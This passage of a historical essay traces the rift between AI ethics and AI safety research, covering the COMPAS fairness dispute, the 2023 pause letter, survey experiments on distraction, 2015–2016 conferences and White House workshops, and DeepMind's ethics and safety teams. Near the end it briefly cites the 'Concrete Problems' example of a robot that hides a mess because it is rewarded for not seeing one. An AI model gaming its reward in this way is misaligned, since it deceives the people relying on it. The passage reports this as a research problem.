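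| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (share of those not rearrested who were rated higher risk) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of those rearrested who were rated low risk) | 28% | 48% |
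| Share of those rated higher risk who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered that its test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. The last row of the table supports the company, since a higher-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

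Both sides had their figures right, and no adjustment to the program could have satisfied them both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend. If the PPV is 61%, as it was for Broward's defendants overall, every 61 correct higher-risk ratings come with 39 wrong ones. A group with more reoffenders will have more correct higher-risk ratings and therefore more wrong ones, spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

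In the Broward data, police rearrested 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both groups, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones. On those assumptions, the difference in rearrest rates accounts for about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found.

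*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability. It set three conditions. A given score must mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, the average score among reoffenders must be the same in each group, and so must the average among non-reoffenders. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof applies equally to human judges.

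So someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters, because the choice can't be settled mathematically. ProPublica argued in reply to Northpointe that the company had taken the view of its customers, judges, and that things look different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal. (ProPublica confused the two measures at one point in this reply, giving 45% as the share of black defendants rated higher-risk whom COMPAS had misclassified, when that share was 37%.) Chouldechova added that the effect depends on what a court does with the score. If a high score brings a longer sentence, unequal false positive rates mean harsher treatment for members of one group who would not have reoffended, but if it brings help, the same errors could benefit them.

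The data also had problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding survived. A harder problem is that everyone involved used arrests as a proxy for crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in "reoffending" is a difference in policing. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to ask this kind of question, which no one can answer by examining the program alone.

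COMPAS is strong evidence that the harms were real and that researchers had neglected them, but poor evidence that fear of superintelligence caused the neglect. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk-assessment tools in 2013, the year before Bostrom's book, and Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on whether such scores were racially biased. After ProPublica published its numbers, at least three groups of researchers worked out the conflict between definitions of fairness within about nine months, even though the publicity about superintelligence continued. Most deployed systems never receive that kind of attention because no reporter obtains the data.

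### The replies

The usual reply appeals to the size of the stakes. Its most careful version comes from Huw Price, the philosopher who had quoted Good to the White House. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price took that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everybody. In the main surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of an extremely bad outcome are 2 to 5 per cent, far above that limit.

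Price was criticising a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His argument works well against anyone who calls the risk too unlikely to think about. It is weaker against Crawford, because a funder who accepts a low bar for taking a risk seriously must still decide how to divide a budget. That decision also depends on what another million dollars would achieve, which in 2016 was easier to predict for an audit of court software than for research on machines nobody could yet build. Price recognised that resources are limited, but thought this was a reason for studying near-term and long-term risks together.

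Both sides can also appeal to equality, Crawford on behalf of living people who face discrimination and longtermists on behalf of people not yet born, so the principle alone cannot settle their disagreement.

Other replies argue that there is little need to choose between near-term and long-term risk. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* soon after Crawford's article, proposed three measures that would serve both sides: a professional culture that values benefit to society over technical achievement, more research on making AI safe, and better links between AI scientists and government. His example of shared research was the problem of negative side effects, in which a machine pursuing its goal does damage its designers did not want. A drone designed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence designed to trade shares should not physically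 attack people.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI can worsen other existential risks even if nobody ever builds AGI. On that view, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to reduce present harms.

These replies show only that the concerns overlap. A better-governed company might do less harm of every kind. But removing biased material from a model's training data, which matters a great deal to someone worried about discrimination, might do nothing to stop a very capable system from pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers therefore have to divide their time between the two problems.

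### The pause letter and the critique of AGI

The argument reached a much larger public in 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time on shared safety protocols. The letter, which EMSNow reprinted in *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

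The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model, which strings together likely words without reference to their meaning. All four rejected the letter within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru had founded, blamed the harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

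In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

Yet the letter is a poor example of talk that serves the people who build AI, because it asked them to stop. The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May fits the suspicion better, because the heads of several leading AI companies signed it and it asked nothing specific of them. The *Nature* editorial, as Price quotes it, called such warnings "a magician's sleight of hand" and said that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price objected that the editors were attacking scientists' motives without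 offering comparable expertise to counter their arguments.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Price wanted to know how large the danger was, while Mitchell wanted to know what happens when rich and powerful people decide which dangers the public discusses. Scientists' warnings can be correct and sincere even when companies use them for their own ends.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) took the criticism of motives furthest. The acronym covers seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres believe motivate the building of AGI. They trace these ideologies to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity"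 to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups.

Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questioned whether a label for such a loosely connected group of beliefs explains anything. The label does reflect a real overlap in people and money, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had close ties to transhumanism from the start. But an idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for example, does not depend on anyone's view of eugenics.

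Gebru and Torres's practical advice is closer to AI safety than their history suggests. They urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of on a system that is supposed to know everything. Many people who fear superintelligence would welcome companies taking that advice.

Later critics have focused more on the goal of AGI itself. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) stresses the commercial motive, citing a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, argued that treating human-level intelligence as the field's guiding goal has created persistent controversy instead of uniting the field. Someone can accept both criticisms and still think that companies pursuing AGI might one day achieve it.

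### Did warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

For years, neither side had much data on whether catastrophic risk distracted people from other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

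One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

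| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

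One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (an adjusted P value of 0.051, where 0.05 is the usual limit). The larger third study did not reproduce this fall. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The earlier result was probably a fluke or peculiar to that sample.

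The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which worry about one danger crowds out worry about another. But they measured responses to only a handful of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also did not test whether talk of bias and misinformation reduces concern about extinction. Some people worried about extinction evidently make a distraction argument of their own. According to a commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a 2025 forum post about the study, Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern issues "derailed" the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

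Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who want action on catastrophic risk therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### Did lawmakers lose interest in present harms?

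The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he "was wrong" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as distinguishing distraction in individual opinions from distraction in the coalitions that lobby for policy. He didn't think the second had materialised either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he had seen many cases in which AI safety and AI ethics groups benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

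Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where they broke the distraction argument into premises and checked each one. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, so they were not disinterested, but much of their evidence is public. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, fear of catastrophe does not seem to have distracted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

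They also examined the claim that fear of catastrophic risk increases investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. They cite figures on public attention showing that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent.

Their weakest answer concerns the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. They compare it to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of habitat loss, arguing that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. But biased software and the exploitation of data workers are international problems too, and a summit's agenda has limited room. This is the clearest case in which the critics' description seems right, though the summit lasted only two days.

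The critics were also influential in Parliament. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The paper argues that neither framing adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries.

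The record contradicts the claim that lawmakers abandoned present harms, but it can't show how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's bills might have been stronger or weaker, and there is no comparable case to test this.

### Why public concern does not settle the question of grants

Crawford and Calo's 2016 complaint was about researchers and funders. Hoes and Gilardi cite their article as an early source of the worry they tested, but their participants were members of the public, and concern is not limited in the way that money is. Participants could raise all their ratings at once, whereas a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects.

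Many grants also depend little on public opinion. A wealthy donor who fears superintelligence can create a research field without changing anyone else's mind, and a foundation can ignore a danger that most people worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view.

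The effect of an AI safety grant on AI ethics depends partly on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a foundation has set aside $10 million for AI and society and moves $4 million of it from audits of court software to research on superintelligence. Ethics researchers lose $4 million, whatever the public thinks. If instead the $4 million comes from an effective altruist who would otherwise have spent it on malaria nets or preventing pandemics, superintelligence research grows by the same amount and ethics researchers lose nothing. They might gain if the publicity persuades another donor that AI deserves attention.

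Totals are not enough to tell these cases apart. A large gap between the two fields' budgets would fit both, and so would the millions of dollars that Crawford mentioned. The useful evidence is what particular funders supported before they became interested in superintelligence, which applicants they turned down, and what else they seriously considered funding. People can be displaced as well as money. For example, a student who would have studied bias in courts might take a better-paid position in AI safety, and a donor's accounts would not record that loss.

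## Conferences, panels and the White House workshops

At the 2013 session in Beijing, people could argue about robot ethics and human extinction in the same hour. From 2015, most organisers put near-term and long-term issues in separate sessions, and sometimes in separate cities. Their programmes and guest lists show who could hear whom, but not how many people would have divided themselves the same way if the sessions had been combined.

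### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute opened its first conference on AI in San Juan on 2 January 2015, three weeks after FAT/ML. Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped fund and organise it. Conn (2015) put attendance at about 80 in *2015*, the institute's review of its year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They wanted candour, which mattered in a field where people had once lost respectability for talking about thinking machines.

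Until then, warnings about AI had mostly come from outside the field, but nine of the eleven people on the organising committee worked in it. They included Stuart Russell, Google's Peter Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, and the co-chairs of AAAI's 2009 panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman.

The programme had four main sessions of three hours each. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke at "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and another session asked how and when people might create human-level AI. One of the remaining two covered jobs, and the other covered law and ethics. One question for the lawyers was what would happen if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads. The manufacturers could expect lawsuits over the remaining 16,000 deaths and no credit for the lives saved.

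So half the programme covered fairly near-term matters, but not discrimination. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, who had just run FAT/ML, are not named in the caption to the conference photograph. The closest link to their side was Ryan Calo, a law professor who gave one of the opening talks. The following year, he and Kate Crawford wrote the *Nature* article complaining of a blind spot in AI research.

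By the end of the conference, according to Conn, "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Thousands of others signed later. The letter endorsed a longer document on research priorities, and Musk promised $10 million in grants for this research as the meeting closed. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction, so a researcher who cared only about reliable cars could sign it as easily as Bostrom could. This made it useful for building a coalition, but the signatures are poor evidence of how many people feared a catastrophe.

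In a second letter that summer, the institute called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, including the sceptics Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni. People who disagreed about superintelligence could evidently campaign together against a specific, much more immediate danger.

### A debate in Washington, June 2015

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, brought the argument to policymakers with a panel on 30 June. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF listed that year's film villains and asked whether the threat was real or the fears were "hyperbolic nonsense". The panelists were ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, Nate Soares of MIRI, and the computer scientists Russell, Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin.

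Atkinson wanted the United States to double or triple its AI research, and thought apocalyptic talk would reduce it instead. According to InsideSources, he scolded his fellow panellists for having suggested to policymakers and the media that "we could all die". Soares replied that even a five per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal". He agreed that press coverage was sensational, and complained that he could hardly appear in an article without two pictures of the Terminator. ITIF's own account of the debate, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ended with a joke about the heroine of the *Terminator* films.

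The panellists' estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. They generally agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed, and Atkinson supported paying for safety measures. He disagreed with Soares mostly about how to talk in public. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes Soares, who said his call to action was not "Stop doing AI" and pointed out that billions of dollars went into making AI more capable while very little time went into safety.

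The debate's title left little room for the harms FAT/ML had discussed. Arkin told the audience that they could not leave AI's social implications to AI researchers, but neither ITIF nor InsideSources reported any discussion of biased decisions.

### "Algorithms Among Us"

In December 2015, the machine learning conference NIPS hosted an afternoon and evening symposium in Montreal on AI's effects on society, called "Algorithms Among Us". Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, all from British universities, organised it. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it (Conn, *NIPS Symposium 2015*, 2015). The organisers named privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as their main subjects. They did not name bias, although FAT/ML had met at the same conference a year earlier.

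CSER's *NIPS 2015* lists separate panels on near-term issues, the prospects for human-level AI, and research priorities, the last of them after dinner. Thirteen people sat on the panels, six of them on the near-term one. Of those six, only Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft, a pioneer of mathematical definitions of fairness, sat on another panel. Dietterich sat on all three, and Dwork also sat on the research priorities panel. Bostrom, LeCun, Andrew Ng and DeepMind's Shane Legg were not on the near-term panel.

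*Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that Ng compared worrying about long-term AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, having earlier used Mars. He argued that even people with an excellent forecasting record could not see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions were useless. Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out AGI in twenty. Ng also said he was glad that other people were studying the long-term problem, a milder position than his Mars remark had suggested.

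LeCun compared the path to human-level AI to travelling through mountains in fog, where nobody can count the peaks still hidden. In the account that Conn (2015) gave in *The AI Wars*, he doubted that the phrase "human-level intelligence" meant anything definite, and saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". The danger was not imminent, as the newspapers implied, but the research was hard and too few people were doing it. He had specific problems in mind:

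- whether a system's goals stay stable;
- whether people can interrupt it;
- how to contain it while they test it;
- how to turn the thought experiments in *Superintelligence* into formal problems.

The speakers came closest to agreement on jobs. Ng, who was relaxed about AGI, called unemployment the biggest challenge. LeCun pointed out that the world had survived the job losses of the steam age, but Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought change was now much faster. Bostrom thought the rise of the human species was a better comparison for thinking machines. But he was cheerful about mass unemployment, saying that aristocrats, children and retired people had always enjoyed life without work.

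Interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system gives the answers it does, interested both camps. A defendant might want to know the reason for a risk score, and a safety researcher might want to find a dangerous goal before the system acts on it. Percy Liang of Stanford argued that the public needed such explanations. LeCun thought their main benefit was robustness, which other methods could provide without making a system less effective. Dwork said people needed a clearer definition of interpretability before drawing any conclusions.

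Conn, who like Krakovna worked with the symposium's co-sponsor, concluded that the speakers disagreed more about when to start safety research than about whether to do it. Her conclusion fits Ng better than LeCun, who doubted that machines would have harmful drives at all. The symposium let people on both sides answer each other directly, which the White House's arrangements made harder the next year.

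### Five White House workshops

In May 2016, Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, had announced four workshops. Those on safety and on near-term social effects were to be held in different cities. The Office of Science and Technology Policy later added a fifth workshop, at Stanford.

| Workshop | Date in 2016 | Place | Co-hosts with OSTP |
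|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Law, and Governance | 24 May | Seattle | University of Washington, National Economic Council |
| AI for Social Good | 7 June | Washington | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium |
| Future of AI | 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University |
| AI Technology, Safety, and Control | 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Social and Economic Impacts of AI | 7 July | New York | New York University, National Economic Council |

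Etzioni opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later, so people should work on issues such as jobs and privacy. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that this set the tone. When an audience member questioned him, he predicted that software would more often behave in unexpected ways as it grew more complex, a concern that safety researchers shared. Crawford spoke at the workshop about holding people accountable for systems whose workings nobody could see.

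In an email summing up the Washington workshop, Dietterich explained bias with an example from ecology. Volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect to find birds, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both collect distorted data. He wrote that researchers could correct for this if the data varied enough, but not if the bias was extreme.

In Pittsburgh, "safety" mostly meant the reliability of systems engineers were already building. The organisers' example, on Carnegie Mellon University's event page, was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. According to the university's *Recorded Sessions*, the speakers on the public day came from universities, defence and intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft, Uber and a car-parts manufacturer. None came from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute or Bostrom's institute. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute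 and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had spoken at a technical workshop the day before.

The Pittsburgh speakers also included Anupam Datta, who had worked with Michael Tschantz to test Google's advertisements for bias. His presence makes it harder to treat the safety workshop as a meeting of the long-term camp. The White House had separated discussion of reliability from discussion of social power, and people who feared superintelligence had only a small part in either.

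### The first AI Now symposium

The New York workshop, nine days later, was the first AI Now symposium. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, chaired it, and its full title ended "in the Near-Term". According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent a day discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare in private, then joined a free public event in the evening. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) describes the symposium as focused on decisions people would have to make in the next five to ten years. Crawford told the audience that these were "the structural issues of the present", and asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks.

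Not everyone there shared her worries. Jason Furman, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest concern about AI was that there was too little of it, because productivity was growing too slowly.

The symposium led to a 25-page report which, according to Boing Boing (2016), recommended giving marginalised and displaced people a part in overseeing AI, making the profession more diverse, and changing two American laws, on computer misuse and digital copyright, so that neither prevented independent audits. The legal changes were important for research like Datta and Tschantz's, because outsiders who test a company's system often have to do so without its consent and may not know whether this is legal.

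Crawford and Whittaker turned the symposium into the AI Now Institute, which launched at New York University on 15 November 2017 (NYU Tandon, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*). It drew on some of the same people as FAT/ML, including Barocas, who helped edit *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017). The MacArthur Foundation supported the report. The institute's four research areas were labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and "safety and critical infrastructure". Its founders considered safety part of their own subject, though they did not mean safety from superintelligence.

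### "Little impact on current policy"

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Its committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called the arrival of AGI within 20 years very unlikely. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

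The committee reached this conclusion without siding with the sceptics. It thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether the fears were justified or not. It argued that the best preparation for speculative risks was to tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while also "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". It also thought that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, as long as this was not the main influence on policy.

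Both camps could welcome that reasoning. MIRI called the result "very promising" and pointed to the passage about research. People who thought superintelligence was a distraction could be equally pleased that the committee wanted to start with present harms.

The argument works only for measures that are worthwhile whether or not the long-term danger is real. A government that tests software before using it in hospitals or courts benefits even if nobody ever builds AGI. But a limit on training very capable systems is expensive and makes little sense unless the danger is real. Nobody with much influence was proposing such a limit in 2016, so the committee could avoid the disagreement. It could not do so now, because MIRI and others want an international halt. The argument also does not help decide how much long-term research to fund, which mattered most to people competing for grants.

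The committee formally recommended "basic and long-term AI research" in general, because private companies tend not to invest in work that takes a long time to pay off. An agency could have followed this recommendation by funding better translation or computer vision, without spending anything on the control of advanced systems.

The committee took seriously the possibility that it was wrong about the timing. It wanted officials to watch for milestones and companies to warn the government when one was near. President Obama expressed a similar view in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, but he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks. If general intelligence were coming over three or five decades, a later generation could then "see it coming and figure it out".

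Researchers at the workshops had suggested several signs that AGI might be approaching. One was a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning, which still seems some way off. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. The committee's example was a program trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models could do all of these within about seven years, so by that measure the warning came much sooner than Obama expected.

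The committee also saw a technical connection that the division of the workshops had obscured. It wrote that "the challenges of fairness and safety are related", because in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to gather evidence that failures are unlikely. It illustrated the point about fairness with a thought experiment by Hardt, in which a website trains a program to detect false names. Invented names are often unique, so the program learns to treat unusual first names as probably false. Members of a small ethnic group with its own naming customs will then have their real names rejected more often, even though the data represents the population accurately and nobody intended to discriminate. A few pages later the committee described the robot in "Concrete Problems", which could also do well by the measure it was given without doing what people wanted. It might cover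 up a mess because its designers had rewarded it for not seeing any.

Barack Obama's party lost the presidential election less than four weeks after the report appeared, so it is unknown whether his government would have funded the two kinds of work together.

### The meetings that lasted

FAT/ML began as a workshop inside a machine learning conference, where its speakers could easily meet people working on safety. It continued in that form for several years, and in February 2018 the community also started its own conference, FAT*, in New York. The conference, later called FAccT, gave lawyers and social scientists a more equal place beside computer scientists and attracted corporate sponsors. It also gave fairness researchers less reason to attend the conferences where safety researchers presented their work.

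The safety community relied on small invited meetings and on workshops at the large conferences. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than a hundred people at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel had met in 2009. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted. Five dealt with longer-term issues, including one that called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Others covered privacy, shared prosperity and the use of AI in courts, but none mentioned bias or discrimination, although ProPublica had published its investigation of COMPAS eight months earlier. The institute called its next meeting in the series, in Puerto Rico in 2019, "Beneficial AGI", a narrower title than the "Future of AI" it had used in 2015.

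Open workshops reached more working researchers. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" met at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, and regular safety workshops began at the AAAI conference and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2019. Any researcher could submit a paper without an invitation from someone who already worried about superintelligence. The workshops kept safety inside mainstream machine learning while fairness researchers were building a separate venue.

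The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) was the best attempt of that period to keep work on near-term and long-term risk together. It grew out of a workshop that Toby Walsh organised at AAAI's January 2015 conference, where Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held the first full conference in New Orleans in February 2018, the same month as the first FAT*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a paper there on the dangers of an international race to develop AI. The next year Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini presented a study of whether companies had improved their facial analysis software after an earlier audit exposed its errors. AIES gave both kinds of work the same reviewers and proceedings, though it could not guarantee that people attended each other's talks.

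The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried more openly to bring the two communities together, and its name includes both "safe" and "ethical". Its first president was Stuart Russell, who had resisted calling his 2013 session AI ethics. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI, and met there again a year later. By then each community had its own well-established venues, so attending meant making an extra trip to meet the other community.

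## Ethics and safety jobs inside companies

Many of the people who spoke at these meetings worked for AI companies or soon would. Their employers usually had one team working on fairness and social effects and another on controlling advanced systems, and few teams of either kind could stop a product. Because the teams were separate, two researchers at the same company could have different managers and colleagues and attend different conferences.

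### DeepMind's board and its two teams

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of its AI technology. *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, an Afflictor blog post quoting Ars Technica, described the board as having power over how Google could use AI research.

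Outsiders had no way to check what DeepMind's ethics board was doing. A *Guardian* article, reposted as *deep mind* (2018), reported that three years after Google bought DeepMind, the company still would not say who sat on the board, what they discussed or whether they had met. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board first met in early 2016, but that its members were still not publicly known.

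DeepMind's managers meanwhile negotiated for more independence from Google, perhaps through a partial spin-out or a legal structure that non-profits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. According to Singh, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind also had a technical safety team in its research division. Co-founder Shane Legg, who spoke at the 2015 symposium in Montreal, oversaw the work, and Victoria Krakovna, who reported on that symposium, joined the team. The team studied problems such as interruptibility and published its results, but it did not approve products.

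In October 2017 DeepMind added a separate unit called Ethics & Society. Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, and Verity Harding, who had run public policy for Google in Europe, wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017) that the unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. They cited ProPublica's work on criminal risk scores and Crawford and Calo's article as research they admired. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight staff and hoped to triple in size within a year. Legassick and Harding's announcement promised advice from independent fellows but named no executive who had to listen to the unit and gave it no authority over products.

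In its review of the year, DeepMind (2017) said its safety team worked to make sure that people could depend on "future systems" and keep them under meaningful human control. It introduced Ethics & Society separately, as part of its responsibility for the social effects of its work. This roughly matched the division between long-term and near-term risk, but the two units' ideas overlapped more than this division suggests. Legassick and Harding also started from the view that AI should remain under meaningful human control, and their outside fellows included both Nick Bostrom and Ed Felten, who had announced the White House workshops.

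Harding later left for the University of Cambridge, but ethics research continued at DeepMind. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues there published a catalogue of 21 risks from language models, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. A panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind's health business had published its criticisms of the company, but it closed after Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over that business.

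### Microsoft and the Partnership on AI

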